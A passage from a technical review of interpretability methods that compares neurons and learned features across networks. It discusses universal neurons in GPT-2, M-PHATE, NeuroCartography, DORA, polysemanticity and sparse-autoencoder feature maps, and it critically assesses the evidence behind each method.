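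$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ in one network and neuron $j$ in the other, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of weight that links them. The shares can't be negative, and every neuron in a network gets the same total weight. If the networks have equally many neurons, the score is the average correlation of the best one-to-one pairing. For the invented networks, the best pairing is P with R and Q with S, which gives 0.71.

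Like soft matching, Gromov–Wasserstein distance spreads weight over possible partners, but it matches the shapes of the maps by comparing distances within each one, while soft matching compares the responses themselves. Using soft matching with CKA can help show how two networks differ. A high CKA and a low soft-matching score suggest that the networks arrange their inputs similarly but distribute the information differently across their neurons.

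### When the neuron axes are special

If networks could rotate their layers freely, we would have little reason to expect their neurons to match. The activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum, prevents free rotation. Take a layer of two ReLU neurons with weighted sums of 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees as before, they become 0 and −1.41, and ReLU turns both into 0. The rotated layer has lost information that the original kept, so the next layer can't undo the rotation. Without an activation function, nothing built into a layer favors one set of axes.

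*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tests whether training aligns activations with the directions that the activation function singles out. The method treats each input as a point with one coordinate per neuron, as in a map of inputs. It rotates a cone about the origin in the plane of two chosen directions and records the fraction of points inside it at each angle. If the points gather around those directions, the fraction rises whenever the cone passes one of them.

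An ordinary activation function acts along the neuron axes, so alignment with those axes wouldn't show whether the function caused it. Bird therefore designed functions that act along other directions. In one network, the studied layer had 24 neurons and the function acted along 48 directions. The points gathered around some of these directions after training, but not before. Bird found no alignment with the neuron axes when the function acted along other directions. The layer had no activation function directly before it, so the function could not have moved the points there by itself.

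This is good evidence that activation functions can cause the alignment, at least in the small networks Bird tested, which learned to reproduce digits and small photographs. Bird deliberately left out other components, such as normalisation, that might also favour particular directions. How these influences combine in a large model is still unknown.

The result suggests looking for matches among neurons that each pass through an activation function separately. In language models, the neurons most researchers study are of this kind and belong to fully connected layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information between layers, and no such function acts on each number in the stream. When *SharedSAE* (2026) matched these numbers across language models, the median size of the best correlation was only 0.14. The models also differ in other ways,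 so rotation may not be the only cause of the weak correlations.

### Matching in image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks similar to AlexNet, each starting from different random weights. Each network classified between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of test photographs correctly. The researchers treated each channel as one unit and correlated its responses with those of every channel in the same layer of another network, across many photographs and all image positions.

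Li and colleagues paired the channels in two ways. Semi-matching gives each channel its most similar partner, even if several channels share one. Matching uses each partner only once and maximizes the total correlation. The two methods often agreed, but where they differed, matching often gave a channel a much less similar partner. The researchers suggest this could happen if one network used six channels for faces and another used five, because matching would leave one of the six with an almost unrelated partner.

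In the first convolutional layer, 83 percent of channels had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 63 percent in the second layer, 37 percent in the third, 8 percent in the fourth and 25 percent in the fifth. Mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, gave similar pairs.

To see whether a rotation explained the missing matches, the researchers predicted each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, predicting each channel from an average of 4.7 of the 96 channels gave an error about 38 percent higher than using all of them. In the second layer, using an average of 2.5 of the 256 channels raised the error by only about 5 percent. The early layers seem to differ mostly by mixing within small groups of channels, which is a much milder change than a rotation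 of the whole layer. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty, so the low match rates there remain unexplained. The networks may have learned different features in those layers, or the relationship between their channels may be too complicated for a weighted sum.

### Universal neurons in language models

A fixed cutoff such as 0.5 doesn't show how good the best match would be if the neuron axes were not special. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) added a baseline for this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other copies, over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of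 that layer's neurons, which approximates a random rotation.

The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference, averaged over the other copies $m$:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar r_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the correlation with the rotated layer and $|M|$ is the number of other copies. If the axes were arbitrary, the excess would be close to zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3 percent. The share was about the same in another model, Pythia-160M, and 4.2 percent in the small GPT-2.

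The cutoff is strict enough to exclude a neuron with a correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.4, which most people would call a match. The researchers acknowledge that no principle determines where the cutoff should be.

A neuron's best match in another copy tended to be at a similar depth, so neurons seem to take on roles that depend on their layer. A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had good matches in the others too. For universal neurons, the correlations with the best and worst of these matches differed by only about 0.1 on average. Many universal neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a universal neuron of their own. Some universal neurons had several near-duplicates in the same network, so a joint map could show a small cluster where one-to-one matching would find only one pair.

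Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used 5 million tokens to follow five copies of the small GPT-2 through training. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.7 percent a quarter of the way through, 5.6 percent at the halfway point and 5.7 percent at three quarters. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. The share depended heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. At three quarters of training, it was 11.3 percent with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with a cutoff of 0.6.

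The researchers also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing the others changed them very little. This is surprising because the others make up about 94 percent of the neurons. A comparison with random groups of the same size from the same layers would help explain it.

### Larger models match more neurons but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion weights from four families: GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. They call two neurons from different models Rosetta neurons if each is the other's most similar neuron in the opposite model. Their image models had up to 5 billion weights and came from families trained in different ways.

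The number of matches in a model with $x$ neurons grew roughly as $x^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for both text and images. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60 percent. Gurnee and colleagues had suspected that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons but couldn't settle the question with the models they had.

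Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with network size. The trend also disappeared when the researchers scrambled which inputs they compared. The trend is therefore not just a result of having more neurons to choose from. But the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, and even a rotated layer would contain some mutual nearest neighbours. The two baselines don't show how many, so adding the rotated baseline from the GPT-2 study would be useful.

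To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features to represent than neurons. The feature ranked $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron carries it. A network with $N$ neurons then solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\;\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. In the solution, features up to some rank $r_0$ are at least partly separated, with $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta}-1$, and the rest stay mixed. Because $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, so does the number of features clean enough to produce a match.

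An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.7$. The fit alone is weak support for the model, since the model can produce any exponent below 1 with a suitable $\beta$. The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest become less selective. The researchers found this pattern in both text and image models, which is better support, though their measures of selectivity are only approximate.

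### When mixed features hide a match

Polysemantic neurons are harder to match, because two networks can combine the same features differently. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and a neuron in the other responds equally to that feature and two unrelated ones, their correlation is $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$. Longon and colleagues showed that small networks trained to reproduce 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons combined the features they shared in different ways, even when the networks differed only in their random seeds. For almost all neurons, the best match between these combinations was below 0.5.

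The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the autoencoders' features instead of the networks' neurons. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because those networks had few features in common. In pairs of ResNet50 networks, the score rose in a deep layer and fell in an intermediate one. In pairs of vision transformers, a newer type of image model, it rose in both layers tested.

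Low match rates between neurons therefore underestimate how much some networks have in common. The size of the error is hard to judge, because an autoencoder can introduce features of its own. *SharedSAE* compared two autoencoders trained on the same language model with different seeds, and their features matched with a correlation of only 0.77.

### M-PHATE: one point for each neuron at each step

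Two networks can also differ because of their training histories. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of networks with different histories went through the same 10,000 further updates. Their average accuracies ended up nearly equal, at 98.6 and 98.5 percent, but the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7 percent of examples and their hidden layers still differed. To see how such differences arise, a researcher has to record the neurons during training.

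Rauber and colleagues made separate maps before and after training. M-PHATE, which Gigante and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows neurons at many moments in training on one map, with one point for each neuron at each moment. A network with 192 hidden neurons, recorded after each of 300 passes through the training data, becomes 57,600 points.

The same test images serve at every step. Let $z_i^{(s)}$ be the profile of neuron $i$ at step $s$, after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Within a step, the closeness of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

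$$K\bigl((s,i),(s,j)\bigr) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert z_i^{(s)}-z_j^{(s)}\rVert}{\sigma_i^{(s)}}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

The width $\sigma_i^{(s)}$ is the distance from neuron $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour at that step, and $\alpha$ controls how steeply closeness falls with distance. Between steps $s$ and $u$, the method compares each neuron only with itself:

$$K\bigl((s,i),(u,i)\bigr) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i^{(s)}-z_i^{(u)}\rVert^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

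Here $\varepsilon$ is a single width for the whole recording. Different neurons at different steps get a closeness of zero.

After making the table symmetric, the method divides each row by its sum, which turns the values into the probabilities of a random walk. A walker can step to a similar neuron at the same moment or to the same neuron at another moment. If $P^{t}(a)$ lists the probabilities of where a walker from point $a$ will be after $t$ steps, the distance between points $a$ and $b$ is

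$$\lVert \log P^{t}(a) - \log P^{t}(b)\rVert.$$

Finally, MDS turns these distances into a picture.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, neurons moved far across the map early in training and progressively less later. Neurons that responded most to the same digit gradually came together. Within a training step, the map kept only 26 percent of nearest neighbours, but the best alternative the researchers tested kept 19 percent. When they compared each neuron with itself at other steps, the map kept 95 percent of the ten most similar steps.

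### Forgetting and memorising

Gigante and colleagues first applied the method to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task ruins performance on earlier ones. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 neurons on five tasks in turn, each with two digits. They tested three training methods on three versions of the problem. In task and domain learning, the network only has to tell apart the two digits of each task, while in class learning, the hardest version, it has to choose among all ten digits.

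The researchers divided the neurons on the map into clusters before and after each change of task. They measured the agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance. The networks whose clusters changed most tended to have the highest final error. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between agreement and error is −0.95, calculated from the published averages. (The paper describes a strong negative correlation but prints 0.94 without the minus sign.)

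This relationship comes almost entirely from class learning, where the agreement was between 0.47 and 0.63 and the errors were by far the highest. For the other six combinations, the correlation is only about −0.1. The experiment shows that neurons regroup more in the hardest version of the problem, but it gives little evidence that regrouping predicts forgetting in general. The clusters also came from positions on the map, so some of the changes could be distortions of the projection.

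The other experiment compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. The researchers trained eight versions of a network with three layers of 128 neurons on digits. Some had penalties on their weights or activations, one had neurons switched off at random during training (dropout), and others received random labels or random pixels. They measured memorisation by how much larger the error was on new images than on the training images. The more a network memorised, the less its neurons spread out on the map, with a rank correlation of −0.98. A map made from training images alone gave a correlation of −0.95, so the method might reveal memorisation without new images.

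Gigante and colleagues suggest that memorising neurons respond to tiny details that few images contain, so most neurons respond to almost nothing and are therefore similar. That is plausible, but penalties on activations can also produce inactive neurons, whatever the network has learned. Eight networks, some trained on deliberately meaningless data, are also a small and extreme sample. Measuring the average correlation between neurons directly would test the idea without a map.

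### What M-PHATE cannot show

The paths on an M-PHATE map are smooth partly because the method links each neuron to itself at other steps, but not to other neurons at other steps. Suppose neuron 5 responds to cats and neuron 9 to dogs, and they exchange roles between two steps. Neuron 9 now has exactly the profile that neuron 5 had before, but the method does not directly link those two points. The map may show two crossing paths, or it may hide the exchange. Comparing every profile at one step with every profile at the next, as in matching between networks, would reveal it.

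The same rule makes it hard to map several networks together. Neuron 5 at step 10 can be linked to neuron 5 at step 20 because they are the same neuron, but neuron 5 in another network is unrelated. Gigante and colleagues therefore made a separate map for each network. A joint map would need links between matched neurons, and only a few percent of neurons in the GPT-2 models would pass the strict test for a match.

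## What a group of neighbouring neurons represents

Neurons with matching profiles respond alike to the inputs in the set, but the match does not establish what in those inputs they respond to. Suppose five neurons fire together on the same 200 photographs, all showing dogs. The neurons may respond to dogs, but fur, grass or the blurred backgrounds of pet portraits could produce the same profiles. If the neurons detect dogs, they should also fire for dogs in other photographs, stay quiet for everything else, and stop firing if someone edits the dog out. Comparing the neurons' profiles with one another does not test these predictions.

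The images that activate a neuron most can be misleading, even when the neuron was trained to detect a particular class. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) examined the output neuron for the class "Siberian husky" in ResNet18, an image classifier. Of 50,000 test photographs, the one that activated the neuron most belonged to the class "dogsled". Photographs with snowy backgrounds also activated it strongly, which may mean the network had learned to use snow as a clue.

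### NeuroCartography: clusters and a map

Park, Das and colleagues (2021) built *NeuroCartography*, a system that automatically groups the neurons of InceptionV1. They treat each channel as one neuron and keep the 200 photographs, out of 1.2 million, that activate it most. They measure the similarity of two neurons by the overlap of their top photographs, $J_{200}$.

The number of pairs of neurons grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the system avoids comparing them all. It puts the photographs in a random order and records which of a neuron's 200 comes first. The probability that two neurons have the same first photograph is exactly their overlap $s$. The system repeats this with 6,000 random orders and divides the results into 2,000 bands of three. Two neurons go into the same group if all three photographs agree in at least one band, which has the probability

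$$1-(1-s^3)^{2000}.$$

This is 22 percent for an overlap of 0.05, 86 percent for 0.1 and nearly 100 percent for 0.2. An overlap of 0.1 means that the neurons share about 36 of their 200 photographs.

Neurons for cars and neurons for roads can share that many, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. A second step therefore compares where in each photograph the neurons are active, using the same overlap ratio for the active areas. It applies the same kind of hashing, with 20 bands of 15 hashes, to up to 100 photographs per group. A match on any one photograph is enough to keep two neurons together. Neurons that overlap by 0.7 have only a 9 percent chance of matching on one photograph, but if they overlap that much on all 100, they are almost certain to match on at least one. If they overlap by 0.5 on all 100, the chance is about 6 percent.

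The steps can group neurons differently. The first step kept neurons that detect curves at different angles in one group, while the second separated them. Both results are reasonable, since the neurons all detect curves but respond to different parts of them.

The system's map comes from a separate calculation. For each photograph, it lists the neurons that have it among their top 200, shuffles the list, and takes each pair of adjacent neurons. It then gives every neuron $i$ a vector $V_i$ and adjusts the vectors to minimise

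$$\sum_{(i,j)}\left[-\log\sigma(V_i\cdot V_j)-\sum_{m}\Bigl(\log\bigl(1-\sigma(V_i\cdot V_m)\bigr)+\log\bigl(1-\sigma(V_j\cdot V_m)\bigr)\Bigr)\right],$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $m$ runs over ten neurons drawn at random from the same layer. The first term pulls the pair together, and the others push the random neurons away. UMAP then flattens the vectors to two dimensions.

Each neuron appears in 200 lists, so $N$ neurons produce fewer than $200N$ pairs. Doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles the work, whereas it would quadruple the work of comparing all pairs. On a machine with eight graphics processors, the whole procedure took less than 24 hours, including two runs of about five hours each to compute the activations.

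Neighbouring neurons on this map respond strongly to the same photographs, but not necessarily to the same thing in them. A "dog face" neuron lies near a "furry body" neuron because dogs have both. A ski neuron and a snow neuron could be neighbours because skis and snow often appear together. The clusters are better evidence of a shared concept because the clustering also uses position.

### What the human evaluation measured

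Park and colleagues asked 244 online workers to judge sets of six neurons, each shown as patches cut from photographs that strongly activate it. Some sets had five neurons from one cluster and a random "intruder", and others had six random neurons. The workers had to pick out any neurons that belonged together, without being told how many did. They made 3,374 judgements on 99 sets.

| Source of the set | False positives | Similarity of workers' labels |
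|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 6.1% | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.51 |
| Random neurons | 30.6% | – |

A false positive is a neuron that a worker wrongly included. The last column gives the similarity, measured with a language model, between labels that different workers wrote for the same set. Labels for different sets had an average similarity of 0.30. The automatic clusters were therefore much easier to recognise than random sets, though not quite as clear as the ones people had chosen.

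The system grouped neurons that shared strongly activating photographs and positions, and the workers saw only strongly activating patches. Patches from one cluster are therefore likely to look alike, whatever else the neurons respond to. The evaluation supports the claim that people can recognise the clusters and roughly agree on names for them. However, the top 200 photographs make up less than 0.02 percent of the collection, and the evaluation did not test whether the names predict the neurons' responses to the rest.

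Park and colleagues unexpectedly found a few neurons that lay far from all the others on the map. The photographs that activated these neurons most had watermarks, the marks that picture agencies print across images. The researchers explain that watermarks appear on pictures of anything, so these neurons often fire together but don't regularly fire with the neurons for dogs or cars.

### DORA: responses to each other's preferred images

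Bykov and colleagues looked for unwanted concepts of this kind deliberately. Their distance depends on how two neurons respond to each other's preferred images. They divide the images into $n$ blocks and keep the image in each block that activates neuron $i$ most. Taking one from each block gives more varied examples than taking the top $n$ overall. Let $\mu^i_j$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ on the images that neuron $i$ prefers, after giving each neuron a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the whole set. The pairwise distance compares two short vectors:

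$$r_{ij} = (\mu^i_i,\ \mu^i_j),\qquad r_{ji} = (\mu^j_i,\ \mu^j_j),\qquad d(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_{ij},r_{ji})}{2}}.$$

If each of two neurons averages 5 on its own preferred images and 4 on the other's, their vectors are (5, 4) and (4, 5) and the distance between them is 0.11. If each instead averages 0 on the other's images, the distance is 0.71.

A layer-wise version replaces the two-number vectors with the average activations of every neuron in the layer. Each neuron's vector is then an average of rows of the response matrix, so the distance between two neurons measures how similarly the layer as a whole responds to their preferred images. In a large layer, two neurons could be close even if neither responds much to the other's images.

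Researchers can also replace the photographs with synthetic images, each generated to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. This helps when the training data are secret or the available photographs lack the right concept. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a "Star Wars" neuron in CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. ImageNet, the standard photograph collection they used, has no Star Wars pictures, so the neuron's top photographs are misleading about its concept, while the synthetic image shows the right one. Synthetic images also have a drawback. Without a set of photographs, researchers have no mean to subtract, so the distance depends on each neuron's baseline level.

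The researchers checked the distances between neurons against human concepts using output neurons, whose classes are known. They correlated these distances with four measures of distance between the class names. Three of the measures are based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and the fourth is based on word vectors. The table shows averages over eight networks for each dataset.

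| Distance between neurons | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of full profiles | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| DORA, photographs, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| DORA, photographs, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DORA, synthetic images, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| DORA, synthetic images, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The layer-wise distance with photographs beat correlation in all 16 networks. The researchers had tuned its settings on one of these networks using the same word distances, but that can't easily explain an advantage in the other 15. A greater limitation is that training assigns each output neuron a class, while people need labels for hidden neurons, which have no assigned class.

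To test the detection of unwanted concepts, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits. They gave outlier-detection programs only the distances between the 210 output neurons. The programs could pick out the digit neurons with every distance measure the researchers tried, and generally did better with DORA's. The task was fairly easy, since white digits on black look nothing like photographs. In widely used networks, the researchers found that outliers often responded to unwanted concepts, but some had learned something unusual and useful, so being an outlier is reason to inspect a neuron but not enough to justify removing it.

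Watermarks can also make two neurons neighbours when they should be far apart. In ResNet18, the output neurons for "broom" and "safe" were unexpectedly close. Four of the preferred images strongly activated both neurons, and all four had watermarks. Someone who knew only the class names might have concluded that the two neurons represent household objects.

### Polysemantic neurons and the limit of one point

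Park and colleagues mention a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their system can't divide it among the groups for those concepts. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that every measure of distance between neurons, including their own, has the same limitation.

Four invented neurons show the difficulty:

| Input | Dog neuron 1 | Dog neuron 2 | Car neuron | Mixed neuron |
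|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog neurons are 1 apart. The first dog neuron and the car neuron are 5.7 apart, and the mixed neuron is 4 from each of them. It can't be close to both, because by the triangle inequality its two distances must add up to at least 5.7, so one of them must be at least 2.8. A map can place it near the dog neurons, which hides its response to cars, near the car neuron, which hides its response to dogs, or between them, where it looks like a detector of something halfway between a dog and a car. A better projection method wouldn't help, because the problem comes from giving the neuron a single point.

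One reaction is to stop using neurons as the units of explanation. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the most important neurons in AlexNet with the most important principal components of its activations. It used two measures of completeness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does) and a user study of interpretability. The principal components did better on both completeness and interpretability.

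One of the completeness measures was the share of the variance in activations that the components explained. PCA maximises this share by design, so no equally large set of neurons could have explained more. The more informative findings are that the components also strongly affected the network's function and that people found them easier to interpret. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should use a basis such as principal components instead of neurons. But this would mean giving up maps of response profiles, because principal components are uncorrelated with one another and a map based on correlation would place them all the same distance apart.

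### Several points for one neuron

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, keeps the neurons but gives each one a separate point for every strongly activating example. If $h$ is the list of numbers the neuron receives and $w$ its list of weights, the example's position is

$$e = h\odot w,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Adding up the entries of $e$ gives the neuron's weighted sum, apart from the bias, so $e$ shows which incoming numbers made the neuron fire.

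A neuron with weights (2, 2, 0) might receive the input (3, 0, 5) from one text and (0, 3, 5) from another. The weighted sum is 6 for both, so the two texts look the same in its response profile. The inputs are also similar, with a cosine of 0.74, because they share a large third number, which has a weight of zero. Multiplying each number by its weight gives (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), which are at right angles because the neuron fired for a different reason each time.

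Foote applied this to the small version of GPT-2, using 10,000 texts from the web. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 examples that activated it to at least 75 percent of its maximum and merged similar examples into clusters. One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, with almost 50 common examples for each rare one. At that ratio, a person who read ten random examples would have about an 18 percent chance of seeing the rare behaviour.

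Across all the neurons, examples in the same cluster were typically 0.21 apart and examples in different clusters 0.73 apart. Without the multiplication by the weights, the figures were 0.31 and 0.63. Multiplying by the weights separated the clusters more cleanly, but Foote judged each set of clusters by the same distances used to form it, so the result does not independently confirm that the clusters have different meanings.

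The interface also links each cluster to similar clusters in other neurons. This is close to what a neuron map needs, because a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars can have different neighbours for each. However, distances between neurons are harder to interpret than distances within one neuron, because two neurons may multiply the same input by different weights. A long distance can therefore reflect differences in the text, the weights or both.

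Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead use a philosophical theory of reasons to compute one vector per neuron, which allows the neuron to take part in several concepts. They report that when they use a neuron's vector to guide an intervention on it, the network's output changes as expected. This is a stricter test than reading examples. But a flat map of these vectors would still give each neuron one point, so the same difficulty would remain.

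### From neurons to learned features

Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with features, which ideally have one meaning each. The autoencoder approximates a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of directions,

$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the current input and $d_i$ is its direction vector, which stays the same for every input. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero.

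Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first fires for dogs and cars, and the second for cars and boats. Dogs correspond to the direction (1, 0), boats to (0, 1) and cars to (0.71, 0.71). A car might produce the activations (2.8, 2.8). An autoencoder with three features could describe this as 2.8 of "dog" plus 2.8 of "boat", or as 4 of "car". The autoencoder is trained to keep few features active, which favours "car". Each of the three concepts then has its own point on a map, even though the layer has only two neurons.

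Foote notes that one autoencoder feature can cover several closely related concepts, and that it can split into finer features when researchers train a larger autoencoder. The number of points in a group therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size the researchers chose.

Foote also added his measure to an autoencoder's training to penalise features with mixed meanings. In a small digit classifier, the features became less mixed by this measure, and far fewer were permanently inactive. But the average share of features active at once rose from 2.4 to 9.1 percent. The classifier's accuracy, originally 94.0 percent, fell by 4.6 points when it used the autoencoder's output, compared with 1.5 points without the penalty.

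### Maps of activations and maps of directions

A map can place features by either their response profiles or their direction vectors, and the two maps can be very different. Features for poodles and beagles rarely fire on the same part of a photograph, so their profiles are almost unrelated, but their directions may be similar because both are dog breeds. Features for skis and snow often fire in the same photographs but may have unrelated directions.

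If a later neuron takes input from the layer with weights $w$, one unit of feature $i$, whose direction is $d_i$, adds $w\cdot d_i$ to that neuron's weighted sum. Two features with the same direction therefore have the same effect per unit on every such neuron, even if they never fire together. Similar profiles mean only that the features fire on the same inputs.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, measured how far the two kinds of similarity agree in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The model uses 768 numbers to represent each of an image's 256 patches and each of five special tokens. Their autoencoder has 32,000 features, with eight active per token, and accounts for more than 88 percent of the variance in the activations. To make the features more consistent between training runs, they required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of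 real activations.

How often two features fired together correlated at only 0.28 with how similar their directions were, so one accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in the other. On a UMAP plot of the directions, lines joining the features that most often fired together criss-crossed the whole plot. Neighbours on this map therefore don't necessarily respond to the same patches.

Some pairs of features had almost exactly opposite directions, such as white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. A map based on $1-\cos$ puts the two features in each pair almost as far apart as possible, although they concern the same property. Ignoring the sign of the cosine, as can be done with correlation, would put them together.

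The map of directions had meaningful regions. The 50 features most important for dividing an image into objects all responded along the edges of objects, and they formed a tight group. The researchers confirmed without the map that features important for the same task have more similar directions than random ones. But grouping features by how often they fire together gave little evidence of separate modules, because a mathematical summary of the co-activations showed no sharp breaks.

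Fel and colleagues made another map from the features most important for judging depth. They altered images to remove some clues to depth and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded how each feature's activation changed. UMAP then showed three clusters, one responding to converging lines of perspective, another to shadows, and the third to changes in texture and fine detail, though some features had mixed responses. The recorded changes are a kind of sensitivity profile, made with large, deliberate alterations to the image instead of gradients. They give better grounds for a label such as "shadow" than the top images do, because the researchers measured the effect of removing shadows.

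The researchers also found that each feature's direction was spread over many of the 768 numbers rather than aligned with a single one. They take this as support for the idea that concepts are distributed. But these numbers resemble a language model's residual stream, where there is little reason to expect such alignment, so the result is weaker evidence about neurons inside the model's fully connected layers.

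Even treating each feature as a single direction may be too simple. Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 represents a patch by its closeness to several landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, and a group of neighbouring features might cover different parts of one region. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason not to count each feature as a separate concept.

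### Grouping features by their labels

Researchers can also group features by what their labels mean, rather than by their activations or directions. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *NeuronEye* to help models answer questions about images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short label for each feature after seeing the image patches that activated it most. The researchers turned the labels into vectors and used these to sort the features into 64 groups. When the model receives a question, a small added network selects the relevant groups, such as "human" and "apparel", and strengthens their features where they are active in the image.

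A group made this way always has consistent labels, so that consistency is not evidence that the features respond alike. A feature with a wrong label ends up in the wrong group. The question-answering results provide a test of the groups that does not depend on reading the labels. On CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, the original model scored 78.5. Strengthening the selected groups raised the score to 80.9, but only to 78.6 when the researchers assigned features to groups at random. The full system, which also weakens dominant directions in a later layer, scored 81.6.

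The labels therefore contained useful information about the features. The experiment did not compare them with groups based on activations or directions, which might have worked as well or better. On medical images, however, the system lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 63.1 percent. The autoencoder and groups came from everyday photographs, and Yan, Chen and colleagues suggest that the features do not cover medical concepts well enough.

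### Labels by eye and labels tested on new inputs

Most labels for neurons and features start with a person or a model looking at top examples. This is quick and can reveal things nobody thought to test for, such as watermarks, but people tend to see what they expect. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) warn in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* that a researcher with a hypothesis is more likely to notice changes that fit it. They published their own interpretations so that others could check them.

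Top examples also cover only a small part of what a neuron does. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a neuron's influence on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs, and the inputs that activate it weakly are often very different from those that activate it strongly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that a whole layer may look uninterpretable at the highest activations but interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse, and so explains several ranges of activation separately.

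A stricter method is to use the label to predict activations on inputs that weren't used to write it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* does this with explanations that are weighted combinations of several concepts, which suit polysemantic neurons. For a group on a neuron map, a researcher could write the label from half the photographs, then ask someone who has seen only the label to predict the activations on the other half. The label's score would be the correlation between predicted and real activations, and the scores of labels from other groups would give a baseline.

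The score should be calculated for each neuron, because a label can fit a group's average much better than its members. Suppose a quarter of the photographs show cats, a quarter show dogs and half show neither. A cat neuron and a dog neuron each correlate with the label "animal" at only 0.58, but their average correlates with it perfectly. This problem is most likely to arise in groups based on directions or labels, because their members may never fire together.

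When two things always occur together in a set of photographs, like the skis and snow in the earlier example, more photographs from the same source cannot show which label is right. A label that fits one collection can also fail on another, as the changing meanings of BERT's neurons showed. Finding out which part of the input matters requires changing the input. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which describes neurons with logical combinations of concepts, used these descriptions to choose words or image patches to insert, and inserting them changed the network's answers predictably.

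The "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 show how much difference such a test can make. For rabbits, foxes, cats and several other classes, one of the three most important features was active all over the image except on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, the activity in the background disappeared, so the feature responded to the background only if the image also contained the animal. Anyone looking only at where it fired would probably have called it a background detector.

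Even a label that passes this test describes only what activates a neuron. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) distinguishes such labels from explanations of how the neuron's activation affects the model's output, and notes that the latter will require different evaluation methods.

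## Whether neurons that respond alike do the same work

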